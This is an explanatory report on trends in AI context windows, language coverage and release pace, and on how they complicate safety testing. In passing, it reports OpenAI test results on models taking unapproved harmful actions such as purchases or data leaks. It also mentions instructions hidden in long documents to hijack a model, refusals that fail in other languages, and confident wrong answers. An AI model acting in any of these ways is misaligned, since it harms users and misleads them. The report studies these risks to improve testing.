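# Context windows, language coverage and release pace in consumer AI models: the trends and what they mean for safety testing and forecasting

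## Basic terms and why these three trends matter for safety

A consumer model is a generative AI model that the general public can use through an app or a website. The best-known ones power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, made by the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The same companies also sell access through a developer interface, or API, which lets programmers' own software send text to a model and get text back.

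Consumer AI models accept much longer texts and serve more languages than they used to, and developers release new versions more often. Developers advertise each change as an improvement, and for most users it is. Each change also complicates safety testing, because any test covers only texts of a certain length, in a certain language, on a certain version.

### Tokens, windows and versions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. This average is only a rough guide because developers change how they split text from one model to the next. According to *Claude Context Window*, a guide from the software vendor Fast.io, a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only about 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.8.

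The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, as its developer states it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. It has to hold the user's latest message, the developer's standing instructions, attached documents and images, descriptions of any tools the model can use, and the answer itself, including the reasoning that precedes it. At each turn the model also receives the whole conversation so far, so a long chat made of short messages can fill the window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that when this happens on those plans, the app usually summarizes the earlier messages.

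A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, do not change. Developers identify a snapshot by a name or a date. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists.

The same name in an app's menu can refer to more than one model. In August 2026 OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol, then the main model for paying ChatGPT users, to suit everyday conversation. Only the Chat part of the app got the new version, while Work and Codex, the parts for office tasks and programming, kept the old one. The name GPT-5.6 Sol has covered two different models since then. OpenAI also offers programmers an alias, "chat-latest", that follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* includes a notice that the underlying snapshot will change regularly, so a researcher who tests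 the alias in June and again in October has probably tested two models.

A release is the date when a new version becomes available to a stated group of users. The group matters because big launches come in stages, so one model can have several release dates. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on September 3, 2026, selected organizations got it first. Paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to follow within days. Subscribers to Plus, a mid-priced ChatGPT plan, got it a day later, but only in Work and Codex, the technology site Notebookcheck reported. In early December, Plus still did not include Astra in the Chat window.

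Developers usually publish a system card with a major release, describing the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day. It later corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and added material on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Because system cards can change, anyone citing a score from one should note the date of the copy they used.

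### GPT-6 Astra in the developer interface and in the app

A programmer who requests Astra by its ID gets that model, with a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. Up to 922,000 of those can be input, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation.

A ChatGPT user who picks "GPT-6" in the Chat menu usually gets GPT-6 Sol rather than Astra. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Sol handles every thinking level except the highest, Pro, which runs Astra and comes only with the more expensive plans. Free users get a smaller model, though it is hard to establish which. The help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them in early December, but OpenAI had promised in the October 7 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes* that they would get GPT-6 Luna from the following day.

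The window is also smaller in the app. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, a third-party guide, records the limits in OpenAI's plan table in September. Quick answers had a window of 27,000 tokens on the free plan and 54,000 on Plus. With a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, Plus users had 256,000 tokens and Pro users had 400,000. Plus subscribers were then using GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat. In the developer interface, that model has the same 1,050,000-token window as Astra, about 20 times what Plus subscribers had for quick answers.

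Users cannot fill the whole window with their own text, because ChatGPT uses part of it for its instructions, stored memories about the user and the model's reasoning. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* equated the free plan's 27,000 tokens with roughly 12 pages of input, while the three-quarters rule would give about 40. The advertised size can also vary by source, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* lists 16,000 tokens for the same plan and model.

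These patterns do not always hold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a context window of half a million tokens in the chat app and a million for developers, but the newer Fable 5.2 has a million in the app too. On Claude's free plan, the window can vary with demand, according to Anthropic's *How large is Claude’s context window?*.

The safeguards also differ, which matters more for safety. OpenAI ran most of the safety tests in the Astra card on the model alone, without the protections used in its products. This is useful because a developer wants to know that the model behaves acceptably even if a protection fails. But the public uses the model with those protections on, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful content, and extra limits for users who appear to be under 18.

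OpenAI tested models with and without a "confirmation policy", which users get by default and which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The tests placed each model in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted how often it did something harmful that nobody had approved, such as buying something or leaking data. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Someone who tested Sol only without the policy would have put the rate at more than twice what users faced. The same shortcut would have made little difference for Astra, but it is hard to see how an outsider could have known that in advance.

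Testing a bare model can also understate the app's risks, because the app adds memories, plugins and connected accounts that the model could misuse.

OpenAI's terms of use forbid extracting data from ChatGPT automatically, so outside researchers who need thousands of answers have to use the developer interface. As a result, much of the outside evidence about consumer models comes from that interface rather than from the app consumers use.

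### Why longer windows, more languages and faster releases bear on safety

Longer context windows create situations that short tests never reach. A 2,000-token test prompt, about three pages, fills only 0.2% of Astra's window, and windows of about a million tokens are now common among leading models. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, and it simulates extended chats because certain problems may appear only late in a long exchange. Long inputs also give attackers more places to hide instructions, such as deep inside a document the user has asked the model to summarize. The app's smaller window adds another risk. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts early on and the app later drops or condenses that message to save space, the model answers without that information unless something else has kept track of it.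 OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard gathers warning signs across conversations, but testing the model alone does not test that safeguard.

Wider language coverage brings in people whose languages nobody tested. The problem is worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training and testing. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers, but researchers usually class it as low-resource. The model has had less text to learn from in these languages, and testers have fewer ready-made prompts and fewer qualified people to check the results. Apps rarely block people from using them anyway. Developers do acknowledge uneven quality in ordinary features, and OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT's audio transcripts may be better in some languages than in others. A more serious problem than a bad transcript is a model that declines a dangerous request in English but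 fulfills it in another language, a difference that researchers measure as the refusal gap.

Faster releases leave less time to test each version and make results go out of date sooner. Eleven weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI was offering a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in Work and Codex, while the models in Chat stayed the same. Two weeks later, GPT-6.2 was reaching Chat too. An outside team that spent three months studying Astra would have published its results after the successor was out. Old models also leave the app while developers keep access, so a researcher could still be testing a model that is no longer available in ChatGPT. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, with no change to the API. Old and new scores can't simply be lined up to show a trend, either. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards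 in most cases, because the policies, test questions and grading methods change between them.

### What developers advertise, what models can do and how safely they behave

The headline facts for the three trends are the size of the context window, the number of languages, and the name and date of the newest version. A developer can report these accurately without establishing whether the model works well and behaves safely across the whole advertised range.

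If a model advertised as accepting 900,000 tokens processes a Hausa text of that length without an error, the advertised figure is correct. But only a test at that length and in that language can show whether the model summarizes the text accurately. Anthropic tells programmers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Safety testers have to check something else, such as whether the model obeys a harmful instruction buried in the middle of the text. With a new release, it is a similar mistake to assume that a higher version number means a better model on every task, or that last month's safety results still apply.

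A test of a model's ability can't stand in for a test of its safety, because the two only sometimes rise together. They did with Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better behaved in most of OpenAI's tests. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model and Claude Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, even though their safeguards differ. Fable 5, which is widely available, has safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without those classifiers, by invitation, for defensive cybersecurity work. Both models would get the same ability score, so the score wouldn't show which requests get through.

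OpenAI's workplace tests show the same pattern among models with the same safeguards. The GPT-5.6 family comes in three sizes: Luna is the cheapest, Terra is in the middle and Sol is the most capable. With the confirmation policy on, Sol had the highest rate of bad outcomes, at 8.0%, compared with 7.2% for Luna and 5.7% for Terra.

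## The growth of advertised context windows and the halt near one million tokens

The first GPT model, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had a context window of 512 tokens, or about a page of text. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a version that accepted about 32,000 tokens. That was 64 times as many, which is average growth by a factor of 2.4 a year. Over the next eleven months the record rose another 30-fold, to a million tokens, with Google's preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Almost three years later, a million is still the usual limit for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

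The table lists models that set a record or marked a change of direction, along with several from late 2026. Context window sizes are those in the developer interface. Most entries from mid-2023 to mid-2025 come from a dataset by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

| Model | Developer | Date | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 512 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 2,048 |
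| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 8,000, or 32,000 in a second version |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 100,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 200,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (preview) | Google | February 2024 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 2,000,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 10,000,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1,047,576 |
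| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | November 2026 | 1,000,000 |

The three companies reached this size in different ways. Google offered two million tokens before returning to one million with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1, but four months later GPT-5 accepted only 400,000, and GPT-5.2 accepted no more. OpenAI returned to a million with GPT-5.4, according to Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), a third-party guide. Anthropic raised its limit from 200,000, at first offering a million tokens only to programmers using Sonnet 4 or 4.5, according to its *What is the maximum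 prompt length?* Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists a million for all four current models, including Haiku 5.5, the cheapest.

Llama 4 Scout is the exception, with a window ten times as large as the others. But Epoch AI estimated that Scout's accuracy on two long-text tests fell below 80% once the input passed about 460 tokens.

### Context windows in the apps

The size of an app's context window depends largely on how much the user pays. The ChatGPT limits below date from September 2026. The Gemini limits come from a help page that Google wrote when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the app's top model.

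| App | Plan | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free | 27,000 for quick answers |
| ChatGPT | Go, Plus | 54,000 for quick answers, 256,000 with reasoning |
| ChatGPT | Pro | 128,000 for quick answers, 400,000 with reasoning |
| Gemini | No subscription | 32,000 |
| Gemini | Google AI Plus | 128,000 |
| Gemini | Google AI Pro, Ultra | 1,000,000 |
| Claude | Free | Varies with demand |
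| Claude | Paid plans | 1,000,000 with the newest models, 500,000 or 200,000 with older ones |

Context limits on consumer plans have kept rising while the largest advertised window has stayed near one million tokens. *We need bigger context windows in ChatGPT* (2025), a user's post on OpenAI's forum, gave the limits as 8,000 tokens on the free plan and 32,000 on Plus. The free limit has more than tripled since. Claude's paid plans went from 200,000 tokens to a million in roughly a year. Safety testers who want to cover what the public can do therefore have to keep lengthening their tests.

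Subscribers can't easily check the advertised size of a context window. ChatGPT shows no token counter, according to AI Toolbox, whose free browser extension adds one. Android Authority reported that a couple of Gemini users had noticed their chats held far less than the promised million tokens, though so few complaints don't prove much.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 30-fold growth a year

Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had been growing about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. It started with 123 models that came out between May 2023 and June 2025, taking the window sizes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It kept every model whose window was among the ten longest on the day of release. Then it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the window size:

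log₁₀(window) = a + b × (time in years)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by the same factor every year, equal to 10 to the power b. Epoch AI's line gave a factor of 30, so windows doubled about every two and a half months. The fit had an R² of 0.76, which means release date accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of window size. To see how much the result depended on which models were in the sample, Epoch AI redrew the sample at random 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The 90% interval for the yearly growth factor ran from 10 to 50.

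That interval doesn't account for the choice of which models to count. In 2023 the dataset held so few models that almost any new one had one of the ten longest context windows. The first eleven all qualified, including Llama 2 with 4,000 tokens. By the spring of 2024 a model with 8,000 tokens no longer did. Counting short windows only in the early period makes the trend line steeper.

The record for the longest window, by contrast, grew about 24-fold a year from GPT-4's 32,000 tokens in June 2023 (Epoch AI's first entry for that model) to Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Without Scout, growth was about eightfold a year over the two years of data, because no other model beat the two million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached in May 2024. Much of the apparent growth in the second year came from other developers catching up with Google.

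### Why long inputs are costly

Most language models are transformers, a design in which each token draws on the tokens before it through a process known as attention. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, and turns the results into weights. Then it adds up the values in proportion to those weights. The tenth token needs ten comparisons, and the millionth needs a million. An input of n tokens therefore needs

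1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons, or about half of n squared. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens. A thousand times as much text takes a million times as many comparisons, and a standard model repeats them in every layer.

The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length. The model's other parts handle each token separately, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. On short inputs, these other parts account for most of the computation, and attention adds little. Attention's squared growth becomes a problem at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

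Long inputs also take up memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to everything before it. Computing all the earlier keys and values again at every step would be very slow, so the provider's computers store them. Meta has published the design of Llama 3.1 70B, which makes it possible to work out how much space that takes. The model has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values. Each key and each value consists of 128 numbers, and a number normally takes two bytes:

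2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 70B has a context window of about 130,000 tokens. Storing a million tokens of context for it would take about 330 gigabytes of memory, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model itself takes up. Each long conversation needs its own store, which leaves less memory for serving other users at the same time.

Developers can reduce the computing resources needed for long inputs by changing how attention works. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a million-token input needs about a billion comparisons instead of 500 billion, but a layer of this kind can't directly connect the end of a long document to its beginning. OpenAI used sliding windows in gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. Linear attention condenses the earlier text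 into a running summary of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before it, but the summary can lose details. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones, which can come from anywhere in the preceding text.

Many models mix several kinds of attention. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, both from Chinese developers, have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. This cuts the computation that grows with the square of the context length to a quarter, according to a 2026 Epoch AI study of response times. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash also replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention.

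### How response times grow with length

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how attention works in their main models, so Epoch AI tried to infer it from how long the models took to start answering. The researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, mostly text from the free online library Project Gutenberg, and asked for the single word "OK" in reply. They turned reasoning off, so on the longer prompts most of the wait went into reading the input. Each prompt also had a new 16-digit number near the start, which prevented the provider from reusing work on the text that followed. The researchers then fitted this curve to the waiting times:

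T = α + βx + γx²

T is the wait in seconds until the first word appears, and x is the length of the input in millions of tokens. α is a fixed delay, and β measures the part of the wait that grows in proportion to length. γ is the curvature, which should be clearly positive for a model that uses full attention and near zero for one that mostly avoids it.

| Model | Curvature γ | 95% interval for γ | Extra wait per 10,000 tokens at 0.1 million | At 1 million | At 10 million |
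|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 0.071 s | 0.216 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 0.136 s | 0.324 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 0.129 s | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 0.218 s | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

The last three columns come from the slope of the curve, which is β + 2γx. For Sol, β is 11.6 and γ is 10.4, so the slope at one million tokens is 11.6 + 2 × 10.4, or 32.4 seconds per million tokens. Another 10,000 tokens therefore add about 0.32 seconds. Epoch AI used a straight line for the Claude models, so the same number of extra tokens adds the same wait at any input length. The figures at ten million tokens extend the curves to more than ten times the longest input in the study, and Epoch AI presented them as a stress test rather than a forecast.

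Queues and network delays make such measurements noisy. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods that allow for random delays, and both produced similar curvature estimates for the GPT models. Sonnet's result is also clear. For Opus, the interval is so wide that it includes Terra's estimate, so it is unclear whether Opus behaves like Sonnet or like the GPT models. Epoch AI also called the Opus result inconclusive, although its main text groups the two Claude models together.

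The study later added newer OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra had a curvature of 11.6, which the formula converts to an extra wait of about 0.44 seconds per 10,000 tokens at one million tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol had a curvature of 4.8, 59% below GPT-6 Sol's. It was slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens but faster at 850,000. OpenAI, too, may have started moving toward attention that needs less compute, though a change in its hardware or software could have a similar effect.

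Within today's context windows, the curvature of the fitted curves makes little difference to the total wait. At one million tokens, the curves give a wait of about 14 seconds for Terra and 13 seconds for Sonnet, but at ten million they give about 14 minutes for Terra and just over two minutes for Sonnet.

### What grew instead of the window

While advertised context windows stayed near one million tokens, models became able to write much longer responses. GPT-4.1 could produce at most 32,768 tokens in one response, and GPT-6 Astra can produce 128,000. Anthropic's limit rose from 32,000 tokens in Claude Opus 4.1 to 128,000 in its current models. NDTV Profit reported that Gemini 4 Neon can write up to 64,000 tokens in an ordinary response and up to a million when it works in the background. Since Neon's million-token window has to hold both input and output, a response that long would leave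 almost no room for the input.

Some long inputs have also become cheaper. In March 2026 Anthropic dropped its surcharge on long inputs for two models, as it announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A request of 900,000 tokens to either model now has the same price per token as one of 9,000. OpenAI still charges double for input to Astra once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, and the higher rate applies to the whole prompt. At list prices, a prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and adding 1,000 more raises the price to $5.46.

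Prices for repeated text matter even more in long sessions, because each request includes the whole conversation so far. Providers cache the results of processing that text and charge less to reuse them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* puts that model's cache price at one quarter of Fable 5's, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million cached tokens. Resending 900,000 cached tokens costs $0.18 on Fable 5.2 and $1.80 on Astra.

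Developers have also found ways to keep a conversation going past the end of the window. The simplest is to drop the oldest messages. According to AI Toolbox, ChatGPT usually does this without telling the user. The alternative is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary. Claude's app does this on paid plans, but only when the user has code execution turned on, and Anthropic keeps the full chat history so that the model can refer to it. Compaction can start well before the window is full. In Cowork, Anthropic's app for office tasks, Sonnet 5 compacts the conversation at 500,000 tokens, half its window.

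A model that summarizes a session several times can lose more detail each time. OpenAI acknowledges that in programming, the lost details may include why an earlier fix failed. With Astra, the company added another method to Codex, which lets the model keep notes that carry over from one window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

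How much notes help seems to depend on the model. Anthropic had Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 play Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, and gave them files for notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This is a developer's test on a single game, so the ratio may not carry over to other work.

With notes and compaction, a model's session can now outlast its context window, and a single task can use several million tokens. After a compaction, the model may be working from its own summary of the user's instructions. A safety test that fits in one window doesn't cover that situation.

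### Whether cost or lack of demand explains the halt

The computation needed for full attention, which grows with the square of input length, is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's halt but a weaker one for Anthropic's. OpenAI's models take disproportionately longer as inputs grow, and the company charges more above 272,000 tokens. Codex also compacts its sessions by default before they reach that length. Sonnet 5's processing time shows no measurable disproportionate growth, yet the model has the same million-token limit as the rest. If the computation needed for attention were the main obstacle, Anthropic should have been able to go further than OpenAI.

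Even costs that grow only in proportion to context length can be high. Cached tokens on Opus 5 cost $0.50 per million, so a request with ten million of them would cost $5 before any new input or output. An agent that made 200 such requests in a day would cost $1,000.

Plenty of evidence shows that people want long windows, but most of it concerns lengths up to a million tokens. The user who complained about ChatGPT in 2025 asked for at least 200,000 tokens on Plus and ideally 500,000 to a million. When Anthropic dropped its surcharge, it quoted customers who used the full window for legal files and scientific papers. Anthropic picked these endorsements for an announcement, and the numbers in them are modest. One customer reported 15% fewer compactions. Another had raised its limit from 200,000 tokens to 500,000, half of what was available, and found that its agent used fewer tokens overall.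 Senior OpenAI employees have publicly advised against raising Codex's default limit of 272,000 tokens.

Some material is far too big for any current window. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had carried out a change across 50 million lines of code in a day. That much code is about 500 million tokens by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of ten tokens per line. This is 500 times the size of Fable 5's window, so the model must have worked through the code in pieces, and it would have had to do so even with Llama 4 Scout's window of ten million tokens.

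Cost and demand together probably explain the halt. People want models to work with huge amounts of text, but search, notes and compaction often let models do this for less money than a bigger window would. Poor accuracy on long inputs may also have discouraged developers, though this matters less now that newer models are much better at retrieval. There is little sign of a hard technical limit, since Google sold a two-million-token window in 2024 and Meta advertised a ten-million-token one a year later. If more developers adopt forms of attention that need less compute, and cache prices keep falling, a developer could go past one million again with little warning.

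## How much of a context window a model can use

GPT-5.4 accepts about a million tokens, but how many it can use depends on the task and on how many mistakes the user will tolerate. A model's usable context is the longest input on which it still performs a given task at a given accuracy. One model can therefore have many usable contexts, and all of them can be far shorter than its context window.

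OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists the model's scores on MRCR v2, a difficult retrieval test, at eight ranges of input length.

| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 97.3% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 91.4% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 97.2% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 90.5% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 86.0% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 79.3% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |

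A user who needs 90% accuracy on this test can use about 64,000 tokens of context. At 80% the limit is about 128,000, an eighth of the window, and at 50% it is about 512,000. The limit varies by task. On one version of GraphWalks, a test of following connections through a long list, GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.4% on inputs between 256,000 and a million.

### How the tests work

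In the simplest needle test, the tester puts one sentence, the needle, into a long text on other subjects and then asks the model about it. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is what writing advice the user got from a college classmate, and the needle begins "I think the best writing tip I received from my college classmate". The two share so many words that a model can find the needle by matching them. Leading models had near-perfect scores on this kind of test by mid-2025.

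NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes most of the words that the question and the needle share. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering correctly requires knowing that Kiasma is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so a wrong answer may come from a lack of knowledge rather than the length of the text. Comparing a model's scores on short and long inputs helps to separate these causes, because the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

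MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, adds passages that are easy to confuse with the right one. Suppose a user asks for a poem about rain eight times in a very long chat, among hundreds of other requests, including a story about rain and a poem about trains. At the end, the user asks the model to repeat the fifth poem about rain word for word. All eight poems fit the description "poem about rain", so the model also has to work out which came fifth. This is the eight-needle version, in which the target has seven near-copies, compared with one in the two-needle version. A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

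In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of one-way links between items with meaningless names. A tiny version might have four links: 3f to a9, 3f to c2, a9 to 07, and c2 to 5d. One task, breadth-first search (BFS), is to start at an item and follow the links outward. From 3f, one step leads to a9 and c2, and two steps lead to 07 and 5d. The other task is to find an item's "parents", the items that link to it. The relevant links can be anywhere in the list, and each step of a search depends on the one before. But a longer list is also a bigger graph, and Chroma objects that this makes it hard to tell whether a model failed because of the length or the harder puzzle.

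### Epoch AI's 80% accuracy length

Epoch AI tried to reduce usable context to one number per model, the input length at which accuracy falls to 80%. It used two tests. One was two-needle MRCR. The other was Fiction.liveBench, which measures how well a model follows a complicated story. For each model and test, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(input length)

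Accuracy is in percent, and b is normally negative because scores fall as inputs grow. Setting accuracy to 80 and solving for the length gives

80% accuracy length = 10^((80 − a)/b)

Epoch AI then averaged the lengths from the two tests. The result is very sensitive to small differences in score. A model that scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and loses five points with every tenfold increase in length reaches 80% at a million tokens. If it started at 90% and declined at the same rate, it would reach 80% at 100,000 tokens, a tenth of that length.

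Llama 4 Scout is the extreme case, with a ten-million-token window and an 80% accuracy length of 464 tokens. A model that makes many mistakes even on short inputs falls below 80% almost immediately, so this figure doesn't mean Scout forgot everything after a page, and a lower threshold would have given it a longer usable context. Still, the size of its window was a poor guide to its performance, and the same was true of other models. GPT-4.1 had a million-token window and an 80% length of about 2,400, while OpenAI's o3, with a window of only 200,000, reached about 126,000.

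Epoch AI also estimated that usable context was growing 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold, again by fitting a line to the models that were in the top ten when they came out. The interval is wide partly because the scores covered less than a year and only a few models had reached six-digit lengths.

One model accounts for much of the growth. The record rose from about 6,900 tokens in September 2024 to about 877,000 in June 2025, when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is equivalent to about 1,000-fold growth a year, but the rate would have been about 100-fold if the data had stopped at the previous record, in May. The early part of the trend also includes nearly every model with a score, the same weakness as in Epoch AI's trend for window sizes. For example, Qwen Turbo, a Chinese model with a million-token window, counted as a leader with an 80% length of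 57 tokens.

The 877,000-token figure is uncertain because Fiction.liveBench stopped at 192,000 tokens and Epoch AI had to extrapolate well beyond that. Epoch AI warned that such estimates are less reliable. Two entries for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ ninefold, at about 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. On the eight-needle version of MRCR, the June model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Its usable context was therefore most of its window or less than 1% of it, depending on how many near-copies the testers had put in.

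Usable context was probably growing faster than the windows in that period, as Epoch AI concluded. It can't keep doing so for long, because no model can use more context than its window holds. At 3,000-fold a year, Gemini's 877,000 tokens would have become 2.6 billion by mid-2026. Usable context was approaching the advertised window sizes, so its growth rate is a poor basis for forecasting what happens after it reaches them.

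### What Chroma found in 2025

In most long-input tests, the task itself gets harder as the input gets longer. To avoid this, Chroma kept each question the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around the "needle", the passage containing the answer. Its July 2025 study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main experiments used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Performance fell as the input grew, even on these simple tasks, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar. The needle's position made no notable difference.

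For the question about the classmate's advice, Chroma also wrote four decoys, passages that came close to answering the question but didn't, such as one about a tip from a professor. Adding one decoy lowered scores, and adding all four lowered them further. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The wrong answer is more dangerous for a user who can't check a long document by hand.

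All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, a result Chroma could not explain. Real documents are not shuffled, so a test padded with shuffled text may overstate how well a model handles them.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past chats between a user and an assistant, a task closer to ordinary use. It gave each model the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and separately only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the days between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. Given the full history, it replied that the dates weren't there, although they were. Letting models reason before answering helped, but it didn't close the gap between the two versions.

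According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind offered the partial explanation that the more attention a model gives to one token, the less it has for the others, and advised users to leave out irrelevant text. Chroma gave similar advice, though it makes a search database for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in persuading people to give models less text. But it published its code so that others could repeat the experiments. All 18 models are now out of date, and the size of the effects probably is too.

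### Eight-needle scores near one million tokens

Scores on the eight-needle test have risen quickly since then. The GPT scores below come from OpenAI's announcements. The Claude and Gemini scores are secondhand, from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published results, and from the technology site All Things How, which drew on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Score | Input length (tokens) | Source |
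|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 1 million | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 1 million | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 1 million | All Things How |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% | 1 million | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% | 1 million | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 512,000 to 1 million | OpenAI |
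| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | 1 million | All Things How |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 512,000 to 1 million | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 512,000 to 1 million | OpenAI |

OpenAI's score rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 57.5%, Sol 91.5% and Astra 100%. Whether the required accuracy is 80% or 95%, Astra's usable context on this test is roughly its whole window. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a year before Astra, scored little better than random choice among the eight passages.

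Small differences in the table mean little, because the companies ran the test in different ways. OpenAI averaged over a range of lengths, including inputs not much longer than half a million tokens. It ran GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting but reported the best score at any setting for Sol and Astra. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 reason as much as possible. These choices can move a score by more than ten points. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three published results for GPT-5.2 at about 256,000 tokens: 77.0% and 70.0% from OpenAI, and 63.9% from an independent site that applied its own settings.

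Even so, different settings can't account for the whole rise from 36.6% to 96.3%. But they do make the scores a weaker guide to the quick answers ChatGPT users get, which use a far smaller window and no reasoning.

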